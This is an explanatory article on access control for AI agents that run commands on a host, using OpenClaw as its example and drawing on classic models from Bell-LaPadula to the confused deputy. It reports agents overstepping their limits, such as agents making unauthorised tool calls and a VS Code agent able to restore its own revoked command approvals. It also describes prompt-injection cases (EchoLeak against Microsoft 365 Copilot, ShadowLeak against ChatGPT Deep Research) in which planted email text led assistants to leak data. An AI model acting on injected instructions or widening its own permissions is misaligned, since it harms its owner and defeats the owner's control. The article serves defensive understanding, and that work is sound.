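# Access control for AI agents that act on a host computer

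## How a chat message becomes an action on a computer

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. For most of its history, the resources were files, databases and machines, and the requests came from people at keyboards or from programs whose behaviour a programmer had fixed in advance. AI agents are a third source of requests. An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, change a file or send a message as well as answer a question. Some agents run on a person's own computer and take instructions from chat apps, so a person can type a request on a phone and have a laptop at home carry it out. The computer the agent acts on is the host. The person who configures the agent, and on whose behalf it acts, is its owner.

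The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project. It appeared on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and was then renamed CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. Willison (2026) traced these names through the revision history of the project's README file. The project became Moltbot after a request from lawyers for Anthropic, whose Claude model the names CLAWDIS and Clawdbot played on. When it announced its final name, OpenClaw reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and two million visitors in one week. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use, but development has kept pace. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, had 933 contributors by OpenClaw's count and introduced sessions that several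 people can share.

Other agents now accept chat messages too. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes how one of them, Hermes, connects to more than 20 messaging platforms. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) noted in March that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could do much of what OpenClaw does. OpenClaw's path from message to action is easy to follow because its code is open and its documentation covers each step.

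### One message, from phone to folder

Suppose that Anna runs OpenClaw on her laptop and sends it a message on Telegram: "tidy my downloads folder".

The message arrives through a channel, which is a connection to a chat service such as Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. Each service has its own adapter, a piece of software that turns incoming messages into one common form with a sender, a body and any attachments, according to freeCodeCamp's guide to OpenClaw. A voice note becomes text at this point. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that the adapter also checks the sender's identifier against a list of permitted senders for that channel. On most channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, a stranger who writes to the agent directly gets a pairing code in reply and the message goes no further. Anna is on the list, so her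 message goes through.

The message next reaches the gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes as a single long-lived process that holds all the chat connections on a host. The owner's control apps and paired devices also connect to it. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. It is part of the runtime, the ordinary software around the model that receives messages, builds the model's input and executes what the model requests.

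The gateway picks an agent for the message (an owner may have several) and a session, meaning a conversation with its stored history. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Channel routing*, a setting for one person or group overrides a setting for a whole workspace, which overrides a setting for the whole channel. By default, every direct message to an agent goes to the same main session, whatever channel it came from, while each group chat has its own session. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the key that names a session "a routing selector, not an authorization token", so a message's presence in Anna's session is not evidence that Anna wrote it.

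Within a session, the agent works on one run at a time. If Anna adds "but leave the PDFs" during a run, her second message joins that run by default. OpenClaw's *Messages* described this default in May 2026.

The runtime then assembles the model's input, all of which is text. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the standing instructions consist of a base prompt, a section on skills (folders of instructions for particular kinds of task), background files that the runtime loads at the start, and any overrides for this run. OpenClaw also adds the earlier conversation and details such as the working directory, the time zone and the host's operating system. Anna's four words are a small part of the input.

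A language model cannot open a folder. It can produce a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, in a format that the runtime recognises. The tool that matters most here is exec, which runs shell commands, the typed instructions that make an operating system list, move or delete things. The simplest example in OpenClaw's *Exec tool* is this one:

```json
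{ "tool": "exec", "command": "ls -la" }
```

The command inside would list a folder's contents. It is still only text, and if the runtime discarded it, nothing on the laptop would change. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, this is where agents differ from conventional software. In an ordinary application the code determines the behaviour, whereas in an agent "the model's output is itself a control signal".

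By default, OpenClaw runs the command directly on the gateway's host, with its sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) turned off and without asking anyone for approval. The command's output goes back into the model's input, the model produces another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a plain-text answer. For Anna's folder, the cycle might repeat four times: list the files, create some subfolders, move the files into them, and list everything again to check the result.

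A shell command run through exec can create, edit or delete files wherever the host's file system permits, not just in the downloads folder. OpenClaw warns that this is true even after an owner has switched off the separate tools for writing and editing files. Stricter modes, including a complete ban on exec, apply only if the owner chooses them.

When a channel supplies the sender's identity, OpenClaw passes it to the command in an environment variable, a named value that any running program can look up. The standard programs for listing and moving files do not use it. They run under the same user account as the gateway, so when they access a file, the operating system checks that account's permissions, regardless of who sent the chat message.

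Finally, the agent reports that the folder is tidy. Fixed rules send this reply to Anna's Telegram conversation, and the model does not choose the destination. However, according to OpenClaw, an agent with the message tool can by default also write to other conversations and even to other chat services. Sending a message to a third party is an action, just as deleting a file is.

Everyday requests often combine several such actions. In an example from OpenClaw, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find out and answer him. The agent then searches the owner's private email and messages the brother, and the owner need not look at either the emails or the message.

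### Who may do what

The checks along this path have names in computer science that predate AI agents. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party, called the principal, may perform a given action on a given resource. Telegram authenticates Anna when she logs in, and OpenClaw's adapter relies on the identifier that Telegram then attaches to her messages. Whether Anna may delete a particular file is a separate question of authorisation.

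*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that security engineers still treat as a standard reference, describes the principle of least privilege. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. Anna's job requires permission to list one folder, create subfolders in it and move files between them, but a shell running under her account can also read her tax returns and open network connections. Such excess is hard to avoid in a general assistant because, unlike a program with one fixed purpose, it needs different permissions for different messages. Krebs on Security observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. An owner who restricts that access also reduces the number of tasks the agent can do.

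The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that its designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

OpenClaw's default path fits poorly with both. The adapter checked the sender only once, when the message came in. The runtime then executed several commands without checking whether Anna was entitled to run each one. The operating system checked every file access, but only against the account's permissions. The immediate source of each command was the model, whose input combined Anna's words with standing instructions, older messages and the output of previous commands.

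To authorise anything, a system also needs a record of permissions. Butler Lampson gave that record its classic form in *Protection* (1971), with what computer scientists now call the access matrix. It has a row for every principal and a column for every resource, and each cell holds the permissions of that principal on that resource. Suppose Anna lets her colleague Ben see her calendar and nothing else:

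| | Downloads folder | Calendar | Email account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | read, write, delete | read, write | read, send |
| **Ben** | none | read | none |

If Ben asks to add an appointment, the system finds the cell where his row meets the calendar column. The cell contains "read" but not "write", so the system denies the request.

Hardly any real system stores the whole matrix, because an organisation may have thousands of users and millions of files, and nearly all the cells would be empty. A designer can instead store each column with its resource, as an access control list. The calendar's list would have two entries, "Anna: read, write" and "Ben: read". Or the designer can store each row with its principal, as a capability list. Ben's list would have one entry, "calendar: read".

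Access control lists and capability lists hold the same information but work differently. Saltzer and Schroeder compared them to two ways of guarding a door. A guard with a list of names has to know who each visitor is. A guard who accepts tickets only has to know that the ticket is genuine, so tickets must be impossible to forge, and a visitor may be able to hand a genuine one to a friend. With access control lists, Anna can easily see who may use her calendar and can remove Ben with one edit, but to find everything Ben can reach, she would have to search the list of every resource. Capability lists make it easy to see everything Ben can reach, but taking a permission back may mean tracking down copies of it.

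OpenClaw's list of permitted senders is a coarse access control list because it protects the agent as a whole. Suppose Anna adds Ben to the list so that he can ask the agent when she is free. Ben still has no rights under "Downloads folder" in the matrix. But the agent is also a principal, and because its commands run under Anna's account, its row contains roughly everything in hers. If Ben writes "tidy Anna's downloads folder", his message can therefore lead to the same commands as Anna's did. OpenClaw's documentation states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools. The supported setup is therefore one gateway for a single owner or for a team whose members trust one another, and the documentation says that people who do not trust one another should run separate gateways.

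To limit the damage, OpenClaw recommends that owners first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover individual commands. When a tool call reaches the runtime, the system could apply the permissions of the person who sent the message, the owner, or the agent itself, and in Ben's case the result depends on which it applies. This leaves open what a system must check between the message and the action, and which part of the system should do the checking.

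## Permission to read and permission to act

Most office workers know access control as a limit on what they can see, because they can open some folders but not others. This is visibility control, and it uses a single right in the access matrix, "read". Let V(p) be the set of documents that a principal p has the right to read. The system gives p a document only if the document is in V(p). If the system checks every request this way and the matrix entries are correct, p can never get a document outside V(p) from the system, regardless of the number or order of p's requests.

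Visibility control does not restrict what a reader does with information after reading it. Ben, who may read Anna's calendar, can describe it to a stranger, and a program that reads it on his behalf could pass it on without his knowledge.

### Rules for secrets and rules for changes

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, studied this problem for computers that hold files of different secrecy and serve users with different clearances. They defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, whether the reader lacked the clearance or had no need to know. The model that grew out of their work became the standard one for confidentiality. It gives every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (a file, for instance) a level L, such as public, confidential or secret, and it has two main rules:

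- No read up: a subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No write down: s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The first rule controls visibility by level instead of by individual entries. The second limits where readers can pass on what they read. If s copies text from o₁ to o₂, the two rules together require L(o₁) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(o₂), so information can stay at its level or move up, but not down. This holds even if s is a malicious program running under a general's account, because the rules bind the program as well as the general. Sandhu points out in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that such controls do not cover covert channels, which are side effects, such as timing, that one program can use to signal to another.

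The rules protect only secrecy. A clerk with no clearance could add false entries to a secret file that he cannot read, and he would break neither rule.

Kenneth Biba's model of 1977 deals with the clerk. Biba's example was a database of transport routes that everyone should be able to read and hardly anyone should be able to change, so that one level per file cannot serve both purposes. He therefore gave subjects and objects a second level, I, for integrity, which expresses how far others can rely on them. His strict rules are those of Bell and LaPadula turned upside down:

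- No read down: s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- No write up: s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

Now text that moves from o₁ to o₂ through s must satisfy I(o₁) ≥ I(s) ≥ I(o₂), so nothing unreliable can flow into something people rely on. People quote Biba's third rule less often, but it matters more here. It lets one subject invoke another (ask it to do something) only if the other's integrity level is no higher than its own. A stranger who messages an agent that holds Anna's permissions is invoking a subject above his level, which this rule forbids.

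Letting a subject read only what is at least as reliable as itself is restrictive, so Biba also described looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level then falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by barring a model that has read untrusted data from authorising actions that require high integrity. Biba already saw that a program can block its own work just by reading, and that only a restart restores its level. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The screen mixes trusted and untrusted content, and an agent that had to treat all of it as untrusted would be useless.

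In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson based a model of access control on business practice. A bank gives its clerks a program that moves money from one account to another and keeps the books balanced, rather than giving them security levels and letting them edit balances. Clark and Wilson called such an operation a well-formed transaction. Each permission in their model specifies a user, a program and data, so a clerk may run the transfer program on customer accounts but has no general right to write to them. The model also requires separation of duty, under which one person cannot complete a sensitive operation alone. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies that idea to an agent's stored notes, where an entry gains more authority only if at least two independent principals support it.

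Integrity is the closer precedent for access control for agents. Biba used the term to mean that a system keeps doing what its creator intended and that others cannot corrupt it into doing something else, which is very nearly what Anna wants from her agent. The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions that its owner did not intend. In Biba's terms, unreliable data has steered a trusted subject. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) turns this into a requirement that every action of an agent must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user tells the agent to follow a document, such as a recipe, the document's instructions also count, but only within the scope of what the user delegated.

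### One outsider, two bots

Suppose that Anna and Ben share a chat room with Carla, a contractor from another company. The room has a bot that searches the team's documents and answers questions from them. It can do nothing else. There are three documents, and the permissions are these:

| | Schedule | Price list | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Ben** | yes | yes | no |
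| **Carla** | yes | no | no |

Carla asks what the project will cost. The search finds the price list, the filter removes it because Carla's entry is "no", and the model answers from the remaining documents. If the filter runs before the text enters the model's input, the model has no price to reveal. If the runtime instead gives the model all three documents and instructs it not to reveal the price, the model could still do so, because nothing enforces Carla's entry.

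Everyone in a chat room can read the bot's answers. If Anna asks about salaries there and the filter checks only Anna's permissions, Carla will see the salaries too, even though she isn't allowed to read them. The bot must therefore use only documents that everyone in the room may read, which in this case means only the schedule.

With that repair, three entries describe everything that Carla can get from the bot. However many questions she asks, she can obtain only the contents of the schedule. She may draw conclusions from it, which visibility control has never prevented, but Anna can check the row in advance and know the worst case.

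If an agent with a shell on Anna's laptop replaces the bot, and Carla's position stays the same, Anna has to decide what Carla's row should contain. She might try one entry per tool. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether models act only on authorised requests, and gives each model eight tools, which read and write files, send email and chat messages, post to websites and update customer records. A run lasts at most five turns. With one call per turn, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five calls, or 37,448 including shorter ones, before counting arguments such as which file or which recipient. None of the eight tools is a shell, whose single argument can be any command.

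Eight yes-or-no entries cannot separate the harmless sequences from the harmful ones among all 32,768, because whether a call is harmful can depend on the calls before it. Anna may be happy for Carla to have the agent read project files and post the delivery date on the public website. But the agent can make the prices public if it reads the price list before it posts, though not if it posts first. None of the 256 possible settings of the eight entries permits posting the schedule while forbidding posting the price list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

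Some actions also cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. Disclosure is irreversible too, but with the search bot Anna knew beforehand exactly what she could lose. Other actions keep having effects after the conversation ends, even if Anna removes Carla from the room. A command can set up a task that runs every night, and a note that the agent saves today becomes part of its input next month. Zhou and Zhang describe messages that wait in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval for them, and helper agents that continue a job after the agent that started them has changed its plan.

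The most awkward actions to control are those that change the permissions themselves, because an agent that can take them may be able to grant itself further permissions. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines a case in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, whose agent could write to the settings that govern automatic approval of commands. If the user revoked the approval for a command, the agent could restore it by editing those settings. From version 1.104, the agent asks the user before it edits the workspace's settings files.

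### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can work out in advance where a right may end up once users can change the matrix. Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite set of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. Ordinary file sharing looks like this in their model:

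```text
share_read(owner, guest, file):
    if   "own" is in cell (owner, file)
    then enter "read" in cell (guest, file)
```

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a matrix cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Under this definition all sharing is leakage, so Harrison and colleagues recommend that owners first remove from the matrix the subjects they trust not to pass the right on, then check whether the remaining subjects can leak it.

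Their main theorem is that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting matrix. The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Subjects represent the tape's cells, rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one kind of move. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether every machine will do so, so no algorithm can decide safety either.

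The answer depends on what the commands may do:

| Restriction on commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs a single step | Yes, but if the set of commands is part of the question, almost certainly in exponential time |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably also means exponential time |

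Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper. One was the assumption, in the proof for single-step commands, that deletions never matter. They repaired the proof, and the results in the table still hold.

The theorem rules out a universal checker that could take any agent with any set of permission-changing commands and certify it. Harrison and colleagues themselves warned against reading too much into the result, because a designer can still prove that a particular system is safe, or choose a kind of system for which safety is easy to decide. *Foundational Results*, a later textbook chapter on the subject, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system of that kind, also in 1976, in which an algorithm decides safety in time proportional to the system's size.

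Anna's problem is simpler than undecidability. She can remove herself from the matrix before the test because she trusts herself, but she can't remove the agent if Carla's messages can steer it. The agent then has to stay in the matrix as one of the subjects that might spread a right. Its shell runs under Anna's account, so it can do whatever the owner of her files can do, including sharing the price list with Carla, which would leak the right in one step. If only Anna could change permissions, the matrix would stay as she left it, and she could find the answer by reading it.

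Even with a fixed matrix, data can leak through what the 1976 paper calls indirect access, in which one subject reads a file through another that has the right to read it. In the model, the first subject receives the right and loses it within a single command. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because data can pass while the subject holds the right.

### A read-only assistant that leaked

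By this reasoning, the search bot is safe because it cannot act. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, seemed to be in a similar position. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could read, but could not send email. Outsiders could not query it, but they could email an employee.

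In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security built a working demonstration of an attack they named EchoLeak. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot for help with routine work, it retrieved the email together with internal material. Displaying the answer then sent a request containing confidential data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.

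Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that any occurred. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

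Every document that Copilot read was one that the employee was entitled to read. The filter on retrieval did its job, and the data left anyway. The outsider held no permission on any of the company's files, but he had authority over them in the wider sense of the word, which covers every effect that a party can bring about, including effects obtained through others. (A program that lends its permissions to the wrong party in this way is a confused deputy.)

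Copilot broke a rule from each of the old models. It broke Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down when it read internal files and then wrote to a place outside the company. It broke Biba's rule against reading down when, while working for the employee, it read a stranger's email and let that email determine the result. Enforcing either rule would have broken the chain, but the rule against reading down would have blocked a much more useful feature. Without reading down, Copilot could not summarise mail from customers, which is a large part of what people want from an email assistant. Without writing down, its answers could not load anything from outside servers, which few employees would miss.

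The distinction between the two bots still holds after EchoLeak, but the attack shows that it is easy to draw in the wrong place. Copilot's tools could fairly be called read-only, but its effects could not, because other software acted on its output. The bot in Carla's room is read-only only if its answers can do nothing except appear as text in front of people who may read the sources. An agent that browses the web can't meet this condition, because every request for a page also sends information to the site. A second demonstration from 2025, ShadowLeak, exploited this in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a Gmail account. A crafted email led the agent to send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have shown no trace of it.

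### What the older models did not have to deal with

The idea of permission to act largely predates AI agents, since rights to write and execute are as old as computer security. Bell and LaPadula listed write, append and control alongside read in 1973. Harrison and colleagues used execute in their first example, and Biba had a rule for one program invoking another. All of them knew that a program might secretly misuse the permissions of the person running it. An account of agent security that presents permission to act as a discovery overlooks work that is about fifty years old.

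Agents differ from conventional systems in where their sequence of actions comes from. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional systems fix their possible calls in code and keep the control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent produces its control flow while it runs, from natural language that mixes instructions and observations. The older models depend on that separation more than they seem to. One of Biba's variants lets a trusted program read anything, on the assumption that someone has examined the program and verified that it handles bad input properly. Clark and Wilson's transactions need the same kind of examination before anyone may run them. An agent has no finished plan that anyone could examine when Anna sends her message, and its plan can change with every document it opens.

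Data has turned into commands before. If a programmer is careless, text that a visitor types into a web form can run as a database command. But a database language has a strict grammar, so a careful programmer can mark the visitor's text as data, and the database will treat it only as data. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language offers no comparable check, because sentences that inform and sentences that instruct don't reliably differ in form.

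Stored text makes this harder. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, describes two situations that earlier systems with integrity labels did not face. An untrusted model writes new data out of old, and restoring a saved state of the agent can bring back data from before a change. If Anna's agent summarises Carla's messages and saves the summary, the file is in the agent's words, in Anna's folder and under Anna's account. *ClawMMU* uses Biba's low-water mark, which gives the summary the lowest authority of anything that went into it. The 1977 rule still works here, but the runtime can apply it only if it has kept track of whose words the model was reading.

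## Programs that misuse their permissions for someone else (the confused deputy)

In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot was a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to serve a party that lacks them. Hardy introduced the term in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

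### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare offered its users a compiler, which was in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file, and it would write debugging output there.

The engineers at Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used. They had the compiler record this in a statistics file, STAT, in the compiler's own directory, SYSX, which required giving the compiler an extra permission to write files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

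Hardy found fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when a programmer wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated job.

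Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of permission. It ran with the rights of the user who started it, and Tymshare had also given it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify which of the two to use. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now request to open BILL with only the user's rights, and the request would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some rights had nothing to do with files.

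Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of access ambient authority, which they define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right people. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present. Commands from Anna's agent work the same way, and nothing in a command records whether Anna's message, an old note or a stranger's email prompted it.

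### Permission and authority

Hardy's user had no permission to write to BILL and wrote to it anyway. To describe such cases, Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, separate two words that ordinary English treats as near synonyms. A permission determines what a program may do to objects it can access directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, whether directly or through other programs. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, then Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. (*Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" more loosely, for any ability to access a resource. In the stricter vocabulary, what is ambient is a permission.)

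Authority without permission is often what everyone wants. Alan Karp, who works on AI agent safety, gave an example in reply to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a thread on the capability systems mailing list cap-talk. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. A visitor still has the authority to see its contents, because the server reads the file and shows them when the visitor requests the page. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

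The example also exposes a gap in some formal definitions. According to *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a right r on an object o such that:

- U does not hold r on o.
- D does hold r on o.
- U sends D a request.
- D exercises r on o as a consequence.

Karp's web server meets all four conditions whenever it works correctly, so the definition needs a fifth condition, that the owner did not intend U to have this effect. Mark Miller made the same point in the same thread, describing the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant gets more authority than anyone intended.

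An outsider can have authority over a computer on which she has no rights. Carla's row in the access matrix for Anna's laptop is empty, so an administrator who inspected every permission on the laptop would not find her name. Her authority over the laptop can still be large, because it depends on what the agent is permitted to do, whether her words can get into its input, and how it behaves when they do.

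How large her authority is depends on how much Anna can know about the agent. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to put an upper bound on authority. The first looks only at permissions, which can reliably rule an action out but otherwise show only that it may be possible. The second also considers how the programs in between behave, and often gives a tighter bound. For instance, the code of a simple web server may show that visitors can see the home page and nothing else. A language model has no comparable code to read, so Anna has only the permissions to go on, and she can't rule out that anyone whose text can reach the agent could get it to do anything it can do.

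### The argument, premise by premise

The danger to the host can now be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The agent may run commands on the host.
2. The agent acts on requests that appear in its input.
3. The runtime does not tie each action to the rights of whoever requested it.
4. An outsider can place text in the agent's input.

Therefore, an outsider can cause commands to run on the host. Any one attempt may fail, because models act on some requests and not on others, but an outsider who can easily try again needs only one success. The conclusion no longer follows if the owner makes any of the premises false, and the available defences differ mainly in which premise they aim to make false.

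**The agent may run commands.** OpenClaw allows this by default. An owner can prevent it by removing the shell tool, or mostly prevent it by running commands in a sandbox. Removing the tool is the most dependable defence, but it also sacrifices the most functionality, since the agent can no longer do tasks such as tidying a folder.

Narrower permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but they don't prevent the confusion. Karp makes this point in a reply to Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, where he writes that least privilege solves other problems. For example, if Tymshare had let Hardy's compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics.

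**The agent acts on requests in its input.** Anna could not use it otherwise, but it may also act on requests from people who have no authority to make them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Training, filters and warnings in the prompt make the agent less likely to act on unauthorised requests, but it still may. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which the average rate of attempted unauthorised calls was 19% for flagship models and 60% for cheaper ones.

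Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses an attack on Meta's support assistant in which a stranger rerouted a celebrity's recovery email. The assistant had permission to perform every operation it carried out. The human support workers who used to handle such requests might have sensed that something was wrong and refused. The article argues that a large share of real authorisation existed only as that kind of discretion and was never written into software.

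**The runtime does not tie actions to the requester's rights.** Mellafe Zuvic tested this premise by reading the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may use, but by default none of them checks whether the requester may make a given call with those specific values.

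To show the consequence, he wrote a fixed tool call to stand in for a manipulated model's output. The call redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default path executed it on a mock system. He tested no live service, and developers can add their own checks, so the audit provides evidence about defaults but little about how many deployed agents are exposed.

One defence is to give an agent exactly the rights of the user it is serving. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, recommends this for an online shop, where the agent would see the current customer's invoices and the public catalogue. A customer who persuaded the agent to fetch a neighbour's orders would get nothing, because the agent would have no access to them. Under the same rule, if Ben asked for Anna's downloads folder, the command would run with his rights and fail.

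The rule protects much less against a stranger's email. When Anna's agent sorts her mail, it acts for Anna with her rights, and instructions in the stranger's email can make it use those rights. A reader of the blog post pointed out that reviews written by other customers could hijack a shop's agent in this way. The author largely agreed, adding that the actions open to the agent limit the harm. Another reader had worried about prompts that users share and that contain hidden instructions, for instance to buy gift cards for a criminal. The author answered that this endangers the user and not the system. He wrote that a bank has a problem if a telephone swindler fools one of its tellers, but not if he fools a grandmother. This is a fair point about shops, but it helps little on a personal laptop, where the files at risk are the user's own.

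Researchers disagree about whether the stranger's email counts as a confused deputy attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where an authenticated user lacks a right that the agent has, such as when an employee asks for everyone's salary. This definition covers Ben's case but not the email, because Anna is the authenticated user and is allowed to do everything her agent does. Karp's definition covers both: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp's is more useful for agents, because an owner who has dealt with Ben may otherwise think that no confused deputy problem remains.

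*Stack Inspection* describes an older remedy that has the same problem. Before a sensitive operation, some programming languages check the whole chain of callers and refuse if any of them lacks the permission. But the stranger's email came in as data, not as a call, so every caller in the chain would be part of Anna's own setup. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, conclude that a check at the moment of a tool call needs a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the action came from. With only the delegation record, the stranger's request looks like Anna's.

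**An outsider can place text in the input.** This is true almost by definition for an agent that reads email or web pages. A list of permitted senders keeps strangers from messaging the agent directly, but it does not control who wrote the documents that the agent opens. An owner can prevent this by keeping the agent away from all outside content, but then the agent cannot read email.

### Names that carry their own permission

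Hardy proposed that programs refer to resources through capabilities. A capability, in his sense, both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT when installing the compiler, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would write each kind of output using the matching capability. A user without a capability for BILL could not direct the debugging output there, even if they knew the file's name.

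Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```text
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first line, the program cp receives two names, which are just strings of letters. It has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name, which means all the user's files. In the second line, the user's shell opens both files before cat starts and hands them over ready to use. Those two open files are all that cat needs. (Unix still gives cat the run of the account, but it could do this job without it.)

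Access control lists and capability lists, compared earlier, hold the same information about who may do what, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that they are not equivalent. An access control list is stored with the resource, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource, and the name can come from a different source than the right to use it. The program can then become a confused deputy by using its own right on a resource that someone else named.

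They also reject the idea that withdrawing a capability requires finding every copy of it. Anna can give Ben a capability for a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to her calendar, and keep the ability to turn the program off. If Ben shares his capability, every copy goes through the same program, so they all stop working when she turns it off.

In a cryptography mailing list discussion of *Capability Myths Demolished*, quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter complained that the paper's comparison picks examples that suit capabilities and never considers that access control lists could have extensions too. Frantz replied that the paper uses no extensions and that capability systems of this kind date from the 1970s. Leichter's complaint has some force against the claim that capabilities are better in general, but less against the narrower point about confused deputies, which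 Tyler Close makes in general form in *ACLs don't*. Close argues that access control lists cannot produce correct access decisions once more than two principals take part, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them.

The words in a chat message are like the file names that cp receives. Anyone can type "the price list", whether or not they have permission to read it. The agent must work out which file the words refer to and open it with its own permissions. In Miller and Shapiro's model, data "provides only information, not access", and all of a language model's input is data, including the part that Anna wrote.

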